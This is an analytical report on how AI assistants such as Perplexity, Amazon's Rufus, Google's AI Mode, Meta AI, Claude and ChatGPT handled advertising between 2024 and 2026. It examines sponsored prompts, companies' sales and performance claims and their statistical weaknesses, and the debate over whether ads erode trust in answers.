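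On February 17, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Perplexity had phased out the ads and had no plans to bring them back. Outlets summarizing the story disagree about when this happened. SBC News' *Perplexity abandons ads over user trust in AI* (2026) says the company had been withdrawing the ads since late 2024, when it introduced them. Campaign Asia's *Perplexity pulls the plug on ads, citing trust concerns for AI* says the program would wind down by the end of 2026. TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026) says the phase-out began at the end of 2025, and PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform* also places it in 2025. Late 2025 is almost certainly right, since it is the only date that fits with Chan's remarks in October 2025.

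### The executives' argument about trust

The executives who spoke to the Financial Times argued that users' suspicion of advertiser influence would be harmful by itself, and did not say that advertisers had influenced any answers. "A user needs to believe this is the best possible answer", one of them said, to keep using Perplexity and be willing to pay for it. EMARKETER's *Perplexity’s retreat from ads marks a split on AI monetization models* has the fullest version of the quotation, which includes the claim that with ads "a user would just start doubting everything".

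At launch, Perplexity treated labeling ads and keeping answers independent of advertisers as enough to protect trust. By 2026 its executives thought users might doubt the answers even if the company kept every promise, because users cannot check whether money has affected an answer. The argument is reasonable, and surveys in which people say ads lower their trust give it some support. But Perplexity released no data on whether people who saw its ads asked fewer questions or canceled subscriptions more often. It may have shown too few ads to detect such an effect.

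The executives also had commercial reasons to talk about trust. OpenAI had just begun testing ads in ChatGPT, so an assistant without ads could stand out, and Perplexity wanted to sell subscriptions to finance professionals, lawyers and doctors.

### Trust or money

The evidence that the ads earned almost nothing is much stronger than the evidence that they harmed trust. Buyers complained about reach and measurement, and the executive in charge of the ads left. One of Perplexity's original reasons for selling ads was to pay publishers. It no longer needed ads for that after August 2025, when it announced Comet Plus, a subscription that passes 80% of its revenue to publishers.

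Perplexity turned nearly all advertisers away, however, so low revenue doesn't prove that they weren't interested. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said on a 2025 podcast that advertising would become the main source of revenue "if we crack it", according to The Deep View's *Perplexity shuns ads for enterprises, devices* (2026).

By a rough calculation, Perplexity may have given up about $47 million a year in ad revenue. It handled 780 million questions in May 2025, and one ad on a tenth of them at a CPM of $50 would have earned $3.9 million that month. The price would probably have fallen as Perplexity sold more space, as it did for ChatGPT. A CPM of $25 would halve the annual total to about $23 million, still a substantial sum for a company with annualized revenue of about $200 million.

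The cheapest paid plan costs $20 a month, so 195,000 subscribers would also bring in $3.9 million a month. Ads on that scale would have lost Perplexity money only if they had led more than 195,000 people to cancel their subscriptions or stay on the free plan instead of upgrading. Nobody outside the company knows whether ads would have had that effect.

The most likely account combines the two explanations. Perplexity worried about its users from the start and so admitted few advertisers, which kept ad revenue so low that the company lost almost nothing by stopping. TechRound states that Perplexity "measured the reaction" before choosing subscriptions, but the public evidence does not establish this.

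### Since the withdrawal

Perplexity kept its free version and told reporters in February 2026 that it would fund that version through partnerships with device makers. The company takes no commission on purchases made through its shopping features, according to Goodwin's *Perplexity stops testing advertising*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience* reported that one executive did not rule out a return to ads but said they did not fit what users want.

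As of December 2026, there was no sign that the ads had returned. Around October, Srinivas argued that an AI company should earn its money from millions of heavy users rather than a billion casual visitors, according to Wallstreetcn's *Perplexity CEO：AI时代，赚钱不再靠流量，是靠帮用户赚更多*, a Chinese-language summary of his remarks. Ads sold by the thousand impressions are of little use to such a business.

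## Amazon's shopping assistant: sponsored placements and sales claims, 2024 to 2026

Amazon sells paid questions much like Perplexity's, but inside its own shop, where it also records purchases. It launched its assistant, Rufus, as a beta in February 2024 and opened it to all US customers that July. A shopper on a product page can ask, for example, whether a jacket is machine washable. Amazon said at launch that Rufus generates answers from the listing, customer reviews and other shoppers' questions and answers. Rufus runs on several language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and one Amazon built for shopping.

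On May 13, 2026, Amazon combined Rufus with Alexa+, its general-purpose assistant, and named the result Alexa for Shopping. US customers can use it on Amazon's website, in the app and on Echo Show devices, according to Chain Store Age. Shoppers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but the new assistant replies by default to some queries in the main search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). By November, invited customers could also order by text message. Amazon did not say whether those replies would carry ads, according to *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026).

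### A shop that sells its own ads

Microsoft had to infer purchases from web addresses because most happened on other companies' sites, but Amazon has the shopper's question, the click and the order in its own records. Amazon Ads calls this "closed-loop measurement" in *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) and presents it as an advantage over ads that end with a click to another website.

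Amazon can therefore match ads to sales more reliably than its rivals can. But if a shopper clicks a paid question on Tuesday and buys a tent on Wednesday, its sales records don't show whether she would have bought the tent without the click.

Amazon can also earn twice from the same shopper, once when a seller pays for the click and again on the sale. Its advertising revenue was $17.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Smith, 2025, *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*). Most of that business depends on people seeing sponsored listings as they scroll, which they may do less if an assistant picks a few products for them. Placing ads inside the assistant protects some of that revenue.

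### From product ads to paid questions

The first ads in Rufus were ads that sellers already bought for Amazon's search results. In the main type, Sponsored Products, a seller chooses the items to promote and the keywords or products to target, then bids for each click (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Sponsored Products*). In 2024 Amazon told advertisers that these ads might appear in Rufus, and that Rufus "may generate accompanying text based on the context of the conversation" (TechRadar, *Amazon's AI personal shopper is sharing ads with its advice*).

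The Keyword describes the 2024 placements as tests that appeared in limited contexts and were not yet fully paid. By March 2025, sponsored ads were appearing in the middle of Rufus conversations, according to *Explained* (Waters, 2025), a post on the blog of Intentwise, which serves Amazon advertisers.

Amazon introduced sponsored prompts in November 2025. It already listed suggested questions on product pages under the heading "Customers ask", and a sponsored prompt is a similar question tied to a particular product or brand, according to Intentwise's *Explained: Sponsored Prompts ads on Amazon*. Amazon's software generates the prompts, so sellers don't have to write them.

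Kumar's *Amazon Sponsored Products & Brands AI Prompts* gives two examples of how a prompt might read. The first, "Is this espresso machine good for small kitchens?", could be answered no. The second, "What makes this coffee different from supermarket brands?", assumes the coffee is different, so it favors the brand in the same way as Perplexity's question about Chanel.

The sources for the sponsored answer can also favor the seller. Amazon Ads lists the product page, the brand's store page and campaign data "and more", and the seller controls much of that material. The list does not include customer reviews, which Rufus uses for ordinary questions. If the sponsored answer leaves reviews out, a shopper who clicks a prompt about an espresso machine might not learn that buyers complain of leaks. Amazon Ads also doesn't explain how it labels paid prompts to distinguish them from unpaid ones.

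Amazon automatically enrolled existing US campaigns in prompts, including campaigns for Sponsored Brands, which promote a brand rather than a single item. Prompts were free during the beta. On March 25, 2026, Amazon began charging for clicks on them, using each campaign's existing bids. Kumar, whose company Adbrew sells advertising software, warned sellers that they had probably been enrolled without noticing. Sellers can pause individual prompts.

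The formats spread during 2026. On Alexa-enabled devices, someone who says "show me mirrorless cameras" can now get a sponsored camera among the results and ask Alexa to add it to the cart. In June, Amazon put conversational prompts into display ads on other websites, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Drives Conversations Through AI Ads Across Open Web* (2026). In September, it announced a format that lets brands supply product information to the AI, according to *Amazon запускает новый рекламный формат* (2026), from the Russian trade publication Sostav.ru. This format gives advertisers more direct influence over what shoppers read.

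### The reports that sellers receive

Amazon gives advertisers far more detail about prompts than Microsoft gives about Copilot. For each prompt, a seller can download the text, impressions, clicks, click-through rate, cost per click, spend, credited sales and return on ad spend (ROAS), plus orders and units over seven days. The download also includes advertising cost of sales (ACOS), which is spend divided by credited sales. A campaign that spends $100 and is credited with $400 in sales has an ACOS of 25% and a ROAS of 4.

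The prompts tab in Amazon's advertising console lists only prompts that have received a click, so sellers can't check a prompt's wording there until someone has clicked it. Since March, the seller has usually paid for that click.

The gap can also make the click rate look too high. For example, a seller might have ten prompts with 1,000 impressions each, four with five clicks each and six with none. The tab leaves out the six without clicks, so it shows 20 clicks from 4,000 impressions, a rate of 0.5%. The rate across all ten prompts is 0.2%. Amazon Ads does not mention this restriction for the downloadable report, so sellers may be able to get the full count there.

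Prompts also depend on a pricing system that is now the subject of a lawsuit. In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it had misled advertisers about the pricing and auction for its sponsored ads. Amazon (2026) rejected the claim, saying that the average cost per click for Sponsored Products search ads stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 after adjusting for inflation, while conversion rates grew 24% from 2021 to 2025. These figures cover different periods, both almost entirely before prompts launched, so they are weak evidence of what prompts are worth.

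### Amazon's claims about sales

Amazon's best-known figures are about the assistant as a whole and come mostly from its quarterly results and calls with investors.

| Date | Users | Sales claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 250 million | Users 60% more likely to complete a purchase; on track for over $10 billion in "incremental annualized sales" |
| February 2026 | Over 300 million in 2025 | About 60% more likely; nearly $12 billion in "incremental annualized sales" |
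| July 2026 | Over 350 million in 12 months | US users spend over 40% more per order |
| October 2026 | Over 400 million in a year | None alongside the user count |

The October 2025 wording is from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, quoted in PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%*. The figure of nearly $12 billion is from the fourth-quarter results Amazon (2026) published in February. Retail Dive (2026) reported the count of 350 million, and Constantin (2026) reported the latest count in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*.

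The user counts include people who tried the assistant once. Stackline, a retail data company, put the number of shopping questions to Rufus at more than 87 million a week in early 2026. For 300 million users, that is about one question per person every three and a half weeks. The counts after May 2026 may also be inflated, because the assistant now answers some searches without shoppers choosing to open it. Amazon has reported a fivefold rise in interactions, but the assistant's move to the search bar could account for part of it.

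### How Amazon calculates added sales

"Incremental" sales should mean sales that would not have happened without the assistant. Smith reported that the $10 billion estimate is tied to an internal measure called "downstream impact", which tracks purchases resulting from interactions with Rufus, including delayed purchases. Amazon uses a seven-day attribution window.

The window limits which sales can count, but it doesn't show how many of them would have happened anyway. To estimate the additional sales, Amazon would have to subtract a baseline, ideally one from a holdout test. Smith does not describe a baseline, and Amazon did not give one when it announced the figures.

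The size of the $12 billion total suggests that Amazon either subtracts a baseline or credits Rufus with only some of the purchases people make after using it, such as those of products that came up in the conversation. PPC Land relayed an estimate that the total is about $40 per user per year, and Stackline's count works out to about 15 questions per user per year. Even if people ask those questions on only three or four shopping trips, they would probably spend well over $40 in the weeks that follow. Outsiders can't tell whether "incremental" is the right word without knowing which method Amazon uses.

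The same numbers show how large an effect Amazon is claiming. At 87 million a week, shoppers ask about 4.5 billion questions a year, and $12 billion divided by that number is $2.65 per question. If an average order is worth $50, Rufus would have to cause one extra order for every 19 questions. This is possible for a tool that helps people choose between products, but it is a strong effect. (If Stackline missed some countries, the true number of questions is higher and the effect per question is smaller.)

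The $12 billion figure is also annualized, and Amazon did not name the period it scaled up, so it may not have gained that much in 2025. If it used the last quarter, it treated holiday shopping as typical of the whole year. The $12 billion is about 2% of Amazon's 2025 net sales outside its cloud business, which were $588 billion.

### How a 60% gap can arise with no effect

In October 2025 Jassy said customers who used Rufus "during a shopping trip" were 60% more likely to buy than those who did not. In February 2026 he said only that "customers who used Rufus" were more likely to buy, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending*. The later wording leaves more room to overstate Rufus's effect, because frequent Amazon shoppers have more chances both to try Rufus and to buy something.

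Even the comparison of shopping trips can mislead. Suppose that people set on buying make a purchase on 40% of their trips, that people just looking do so on 10%, and that using the assistant changes neither rate. If people set on buying open the assistant more often, perhaps to check whether a dishwasher will fit under the counter, trips that include it will end in a purchase more often even though it has no effect on sales.

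| Per 10,000 shopping trips | Assistant used | Assistant not used |
|---|---|---|
| Trips by people set on buying | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Trips by people just looking | 800 | 6,000 |
| Purchases by people set on buying | 480 | 800 |
| Purchases by people just looking | 80 | 600 |
| All purchases | 560 | 1,400 |
| Purchase rate | 28% | 17.5% |

The purchase rate is 60% higher on trips with the assistant (28 / 17.5 = 1.6), but the same people would still make all 1,960 purchases if Amazon switched the assistant off. The inputs are invented and chosen to produce a 60% gap, so the example shows only that Amazon's figure could occur even if the assistant had no effect.

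This kind of selection is likely because Amazon puts suggested questions on product pages, where shoppers have already found something they might buy. But the gap could also understate the assistant's real effect, if the people who ask for help are mostly undecided shoppers who would otherwise leave.

Amazon (2026) claimed in its July results that the assistant's users spend over 40% more per order, but this claim has the same weakness. People may use the assistant more often for large purchases. Few need advice to reorder dish soap, and Amazon promotes the assistant as a way to create shopping guides "for big purchases". Suppose small orders cost $20 and large ones cost $120. If 20% of non-users' orders are large, their average is $40. If 36% of users' orders are large, their average is $56, which is 40% higher, even if the assistant didn't persuade anyone to spend more.

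### The assistant's effect and the ads' effect

None of these claims shows how well the ads work. The assistant could raise Amazon's sales even if it carried no ads, and an ad could help one brand without raising Amazon's total sales. The table below follows 1,000 people shopping for a kettle, with two brands to choose from.

| Kettles sold | Brand A | Brand B | Amazon's total |
|---|---|---|---|
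| No assistant | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| Assistant without ads | 60 | 44 | 104 |
| Assistant with ads for Brand B | 50 | 54 | 104 |

The assistant brings Amazon four extra sales. The ads bring Brand B ten extra sales, all taken from Brand A, so Amazon's total stays the same. Amazon still earns money from the ad clicks. Brand A may then buy ads as well to win back the customers it lost.

According to Smith, Business Insider saw Amazon planning documents that projected Rufus would indirectly contribute over $700 million to operating profit in 2025 and $1.2 billion by 2027. The projections reportedly included revenue from ads in Rufus's answers, so some of the forecast profit would come from sellers' ad budgets, whether or not the assistant led shoppers to buy more.

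Sellers also worry about losing customers to rivals inside the assistant. In *Is Rufus undermining Amazon sellers?*, a thread on Amazon's seller forum, a brand owner complained that Rufus offered to show alternatives after a shopper had put the brand's product in the cart. The seller was spending thousands of dollars a month on ads to attract shoppers, and suspected that the offer had contributed to a sharp drop in sales. One complaint doesn't establish the cause, but if such offers are common, they could cost sellers sales. An ad report would show a paid click and no order, but not that Rufus had suggested another product.

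### Results from the ads themselves

Amazon's most direct claim about the ads, in the June 2026 Amazon Ads post, is that adding prompts to a Sponsored Brands ad "drives a 6% increase in conversions". The word "drives" implies that prompts cause the increase, but Amazon gave no dates, sample size or comparison group. Some of those conversions could also be orders the brand would have received anyway through its unpaid listings.

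Even a real 6% increase in orders may not cover the cost of the extra clicks. A brand with 500 orders from a campaign would gain 30. If it makes $15 on each order before advertising costs, the extra orders are worth $450. At $1 a click, the brand would lose money if the prompts brought more than 450 extra clicks.

According to the same post, almost 20% of the people who interact with a prompt continue discussing the brand with the assistant. Some of the others may have got the answer they wanted. Amazon gave no equivalent figure for unpaid questions, so it is hard to know whether 20% is high.

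In April 2026, The Information reported results for sponsored prompts, citing people familiar with the program. Prompts brought advertisers much less traffic than ordinary search ads but were more cost-efficient, according to a summary of the report in Tech & Business' *Amazon's AI Shopping Assistant Rufus Tests Sponsored Prompts*, which gave no figures. Both findings are plausible for a small format that appears beside specific products. But Amazon did not charge for prompts until late March, so any results from the beta would make them look cheaper than they are now.

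Agencies have offered more predictions than results. Walker (2026), who runs retail advertising at the agency Acadia, asked hypothetically in *Advertising in the Age of Rufus* what would happen if 30% of ad spending on Amazon flowed through prompts within six months. Sellers can download figures for their own campaigns, but average impressions, click-through rates and shares of spending across many sellers are still hard to find publicly.

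Little outside research covers the assistant's unpaid recommendations either. PPC Land reported a Workflow Labs finding that most brands leave about half of the hidden data fields in their Amazon listings empty. According to PPC Land, Amazon's software then can't classify a product correctly, and Rufus leaves it out of relevant answers. If so, sellers may be able to gain recommendations for free by filling in the fields, which would be worth trying before paying for prompts.

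The academic study *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) examined whether language models could stand in for human customers when researchers evaluate shopping assistants. Its human participants carried out two hypothetical shopping tasks with Rufus while a browser extension recorded their actions. Researchers can use such recordings to study how people question the assistant and react to its suggestions. But because the tasks were hypothetical, the recordings can't show whether Rufus leads people to spend more of their own money.

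## Google and other companies: who adopted ads and who declined, 2025 to 2026

Google, like Amazon, already had a large advertising business when it added AI to its products. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned $63.35 billion of its $127.58 billion in revenue from search in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google has extended its search ads to its AI products one at a time, leaving its assistant, the Gemini app, until last.

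Google began with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of some search results, and announced ads there in October 2024, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024). In May 2025 it launched ads in AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, according to Schwartz's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (2026). Bloomberg reported that month that Google was also placing ads in chatbots from the start-ups iAsk and Liner, according to PYMNTS's *Google Denies Report It Plans to Bring Ads to AI Chatbot Gemini*.

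### How an ad reaches an AI answer

Google can show an ad above, below or inside an AI Overview. Ads above and below go through the ordinary search auction in more than 200 markets. Ads inside appear only in English and in 12 countries, and must fit both the user's question and the summary, according to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*. Google gives the example of someone who asks why their pool is green and how to clean it. The person hasn't asked to buy anything, but if the summary suggests vacuuming, Google can show ads for pool vacuum cleaners.

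The text of the summary therefore affects which advertisers can compete. If it recommended only a chemical treatment, ads for vacuums probably would not appear. Google does not offer advertisers influence over the summary, but a summary that mentions more products allows for more ads. Google keeps ads out of AI Overviews for some sensitive categories, including alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare and politics.

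Advertisers cannot buy these placements separately or opt out of them. Google fills them from existing campaigns if the advertiser lets Google's software choose the searches. One way to do this is broad match, which lets an advertiser that picks the keyword "pool vacuum" also appear for "why is my pool green". According to Search Engine Land's *Ginny Marvin clarifies AI Max, AI Search ads*, Marvin, who answers advertisers' questions for Google, said that broad match also qualifies a campaign for AI Mode. *Google tests traditional Search campaigns in AI Mode* (Adegbola, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Google began testing narrower keywords in AI Mode too, for users who make clear what they want.

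### Paid recommendations and targeted offers

Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of two ad formats for AI Mode in May. Google's Gemini model writes a Conversational Discovery ad to suit the user's question, such as how to make a home smell like a spa. A Highlighted Answer is a sponsored entry within a list of recommendations, such as language apps for a trip. OpenAI instead keeps its ads in a box below the answer.

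Both formats include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", which is Gemini's evaluation of the product, shown beside the advertiser's own material. The advertiser doesn't write the explainer, but Google earns money from the ad. In the same announcement, Google described a similar explainer for shopping ads on ordinary search pages as "highlighting why your product may be the right choice". An explainer with that purpose seems unlikely to mention a product's drawbacks, such as an espresso machine being hard to clean.

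Google has also been testing Direct Offers, which show shoppers a deal while they research a purchase in AI Mode. The pilot began in January 2026 with brands including Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal. In May Google said brands would soon be able to supply products and limits and let Gemini put together the deal.

A targeted discount can lose money even when many people accept it. Suppose a shop pays $50 for a jacket, sells it for $100, and offers $20 off to people researching jackets. If 100 people accept, the shop records $8,000 in sales. But if 70 of them would have paid full price, the shop gives up $1,400 in profit on those buyers and gains $900 from the other 30. That leaves it $500 worse off than if it had offered no discount, before paying for any ads.

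Google increased the number of ad placements during the autumn. By the end of August, it was showing rows of shopping ads within and below AI Mode answers, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit*. In October, it announced ads on follow-up questions in the United States and an expansion to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia. Until then, AI Mode had no ads outside the United States, according to Sood (2026) in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*. In November, Schwartz (2026) showed a single query with four ads in *Google AI Mode With Four Ads*, but was not sure that this was new.

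### What advertisers can see

Google does not report ad results separately for AI Overviews or AI Mode. It counts these ads with others at the top of the search page, so advertisers cannot work out a click-through rate, cost per click or return on ad spend for either product. Marvin said in 2026 that Google was still considering what separate reports should look like. Microsoft cited privacy for withholding Copilot totals, but Google says on its help page only that the ads are at an early stage and that it focuses its reports on what is "most actionable".

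Google gives advertisers a list of the searches that triggered their ads. Longer searches in that list might indicate AI Mode use, since Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said AI Mode questions are about three times as long as ordinary searches. Kerhoas (2026), in *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports*, examined more than 400 accounts and found no clear shift toward longer searches.

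This could mean that Google leaves AI Mode questions out of the list or shortens them, or it could mean that few of the ads ran in AI Mode. For example, if ordinary searches average four words and AI Mode questions twelve, a list with 5% of its entries from AI Mode would average 4.4 words. At 1%, the average would be 4.08, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

Google is also testing a measure called Qualified Future Conversions, which estimates conversions up to 180 days after someone interacts with an ad. It may help companies whose customers take months to decide, but it also lets Google credit more sales to its ads.

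### Google's performance claims

In October 2026 Google said that click-through rates were "already similar between sponsored and organic product list items within AI Mode". Google was comparing sponsored products with unpaid ones in AI Mode, so the claim doesn't show how AI Mode ads compare with ordinary search ads. Google gave no rates, and the claim does not cover text ads, as Schwartz noted.

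Similar click rates could mean that the ads are as useful as the unpaid products, or that people don't notice the "Sponsored" label. Position also affects click rates. Suppose shoppers click on any product twice as often in first place as in third. If a sponsored product in first place and an unpaid one in third both have a click rate of 1%, the sponsored product would get only 0.5% in third place.

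Google's May announcement also said that 75% of people "report making faster, more confident decisions using AI Mode". The figure comes from an online survey that Google commissioned from the polling company Ipsos in December 2025. All 13,189 respondents were shoppers who used AI Overviews, AI Mode or both, so the survey left out people who had tried these products and given up on them. The survey covered 25 countries, but AI Mode carried ads only in the United States at the time, so most respondents had probably never seen one. The 75% figure is therefore not evidence that ads in AI Mode work.

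For ads in AI Overviews, Google says people find them helpful and cites internal data from 2024, without a number or a comparison.

Google executives told investors in October 2026 that AI Mode earns less than traditional search, according to *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-drafted article that draws on Digiday. This is the company's most informative statement, and it is more credible than a favorable claim would be because Google had no obvious reason to understate its earnings.

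Google's search revenue rose 12% in the third quarter, while the number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years. Google didn't disclose that rate. If it was 20%, for example, revenue per search would have fallen by about 7% (1.12 / 1.20 = 0.93).

Lower earnings in AI Mode don't necessarily mean its ads perform badly. Google may show fewer of them per question, and that quarter it showed none in AI Mode outside the United States. The 12.6% fall in Alphabet's shares is even weaker evidence of ad performance, because the company also reported a 24% drop in net income, mostly due to investment losses.

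### The Gemini app

Google's public position on ads in the Gemini app changed within months. After Adweek reported that Google had told advertisers to expect ads there, Google's vice president for global ads, Dan Taylor, wrote in December 2025 that there were "no current plans" for them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025). Google repeated this in January 2026. By March, senior vice president Nick Fox was "not ruling out" ads and said that lessons from AI Mode would probably carry over to Gemini, according to The Keyword's *Google Outlines AI Ads Strategy as Gemini Hits 750M Users*. In April, chief business officer Philipp Schindler also said that formats that worked in AI Mode could move to Gemini, according to Android Authority (2026).

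On December 1, 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, was hiring an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app. The listing describes models that combine clues from several messages to tell when someone might want to buy something. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that after the Bureau contacted Google, the company changed the job title from "GeminiApp Ads" to "GeminiApp Monetization" but left the description as it was. Google declined to comment and pointed the Bureau to its remarks from April.

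The listing is strong evidence that Google now intends to build Gemini ads, though it gives no launch date. Google may be waiting because the app, which reached 1 billion users by October, faces competition from other free assistants. Google can learn first from AI Mode, where people already expect to see ads.

### Chat data and ads on other pages

Meta shows no ads in chats with its assistant, Meta AI, but uses the chats to target ads elsewhere. Someone who asks about hiking trails may later see an ad for boots on Instagram. According to Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, Meta uses both typed and spoken chats this way, except those on topics it lists as sensitive. Users cannot opt out, but Meta does not do this in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

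The boot seller's clicks and sales are counted in its Instagram results, so Meta AI has no click-through rate of its own to compare with ChatGPT's. Meta would need a holdout test of the chat data itself to measure what the chats add to those results.

An October 2026 change to Google's privacy policy lets information from Gmail, Photos and Drive shape ads in AI Mode if the user has connected those services, according to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) and *Google Can Now Use Your Photos And Drive Data* (Bonnett, 2026). This data could make ads more relevant, but it could also make them look more effective than they are. For example, Gmail receipts might identify a coffee company's regular customers, who would click on its ads and buy coffee they were going to order anyway. Zoltan found that Google does not use chats in the Gemini app for ads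 by default, and advised readers not to connect those chats to AI Mode.

In August 2025, Elon Musk promised advertisers paid placement in Grok, the assistant developed by his company xAI, but Zoltan had found no launch by December 6, 2026. Snap, which owns Snapchat, began testing sponsored links in its assistant, My AI, in 2023. That September, Microsoft announced that it would supply ads for My AI.

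### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's reply

Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. It promoted the pledge with a Super Bowl campaign whose slogan was that ads were coming to AI, but not to Claude. In one commercial, a man asks for help getting fit, and the actor playing the assistant breaks off to sell him insoles that would make him look taller. The game was on February 8, the day before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT.

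In its announcement, Anthropic gave the example of someone who tells an assistant about trouble sleeping. A company without advertisers has no reason to aim for anything but a useful answer, while one that sells ads could also gain if the person buys something. Anthropic objected even to ads that are separate from the answer, arguing that they reward a company for keeping people in the chat when the most useful answer may be short.

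This argument is a prediction that a company will give advertisers more room as it comes to rely on their money, so it can hold even if ads don't influence answers today. Google's record fits the part about giving advertisers more room, since the company has moved from ads around AI summaries to sponsored entries in lists of recommendations. This doesn't show that ads have changed the unpaid parts of Google's answers.

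Anthropic also had less to lose than OpenAI by refusing ads, because it earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers. Selling subscriptions also tempts a company to limit its free version so that more people upgrade. Anthropic left open the possibility of running ads later, saying that it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that the commercials were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI's rules forbid the kind of ads they depicted. He accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people and said OpenAI needed to reach the billions who cannot pay for a subscription.

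Altman was right that the commercials did not depict ChatGPT's format, and his point about access is also strong. Most ChatGPT users don't subscribe, and without ads they might have had fewer messages or a weaker model. Someone who can't afford $20 a month may well prefer a good assistant with ads to a worse one without them. But keeping ads separate from answers does not settle Anthropic's concern about incentives. OpenAI says advertisers cannot shape or rank ChatGPT's answers, but as Zoltan points out, nobody outside the company can verify this.

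Claude still had no ads on December 6, 2026, while OpenAI had extended ads in ChatGPT to 89 countries by October 21. OpenAI also shows ads to subscribers on its Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States, so the ads don't only fund free access.

Ads may still cover only a small part of what OpenAI spends on free users. AdExchanger reported a $1 billion annualized run rate, which works out to about $1.20 a year for each of the roughly 850 million people who used ChatGPT without a subscription in early 2026. Many of them lived in countries without ads at the time, so the amount per person who saw ads would be higher. Outsiders would also need to know how much OpenAI spends per free user to judge what share the ads cover.

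## The ChatGPT ads test, January to April 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, with a small share of its US users. Like Perplexity, it had no existing ad business. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had often said over the previous two years that he would prefer not to have one.

### From a last resort to a launch

On May 1, 2024 (Harvard Magazine, 2024), Altman told an audience at Harvard that ads were "a last resort" for OpenAI and that combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling", according to The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026). He also said he liked that people paid for ChatGPT and that they knew advertisers did not influence its answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot*.

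Altman's position softened in 2025. In Stratechery's March 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer argued that a company serving billions of people would need advertising. "I hope not," Altman replied, though he said he was not opposed to it. He preferred an affiliate fee, a commission of perhaps 2% on products users found with ChatGPT's research tool and then bought, and said OpenAI would never take money to change which products came up. The commission on a $200 coffee grinder would be $4. At the price OpenAI charged for ads eleven months later, it earned the same amount by showing 67 ads, whether or not anyone bought anything.

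By October Altman was praising Instagram's ads, which had led him to products he would not have found otherwise. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said there was probably "some cool ad product" that would benefit users, but that he did not yet know what it was. But Search Engine Land reported at the time that OpenAI was already hiring for an ad business and that an internal document forecast $1 billion from "free user monetization" in 2026.

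Altman paused the advertising work on December 2, 2025, when he told staff to focus on ChatGPT itself because Google's Gemini had overtaken OpenAI on benchmark tests, according to PPC Land. That same week, users complained of what looked like ads for Peloton and Target in their chats. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said these were suggestions for apps that work inside ChatGPT, with "no financial component", according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI backtracks on app suggestions in ChatGPT amid ad confusion*. He conceded that OpenAI "fell short", and the company switched the suggestions off while it made them more precise, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said any screenshots were "either not real or not ads", according to Gizmodo.

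Turley seems to have counted something as an ad only if a company had paid for it. Chen also cared about how it looked to users, who can't tell whether Target paid. Labels on paid cards help users only if they can trust that everything without a label is unpaid.

OpenAI announced the test on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. Fidji Simo, who had taken over the company's products from Altman, set out five principles, including answer independence, privacy from advertisers and a permanent option to avoid ads. Simo also pledged that OpenAI would not optimize for the time people spend in ChatGPT. This pledge bears directly on Anthropic's objection, a few weeks later, that ads reward a company for keeping people in the chat. When OpenAI restated the principles at launch, it left out the sentence about time spent, though it said the test put the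 January principles into practice.

### How the test worked

Only logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans were eligible to see ads, and OpenAI started by showing them to some of those users, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. People on the more expensive plans, and on business and education plans, saw no ads.

Each ad appeared alone, as a labeled card below the answer. OpenAI chose it by comparing advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and ad interactions, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If several advertisers fitted, OpenAI showed the most relevant one first. By default, someone who asked about marathon training in January could see an ad for running shoes under a question about weekend plans in February. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* described the targeting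 as contextual, meaning based on the current conversation and not on who is reading, but this was accurate only for users who had turned personalization off.

OpenAI kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics", such as health, mental health and politics. It also showed no ads to users who said they were under 18 or who it predicted were under 18. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, not chats or personal details.

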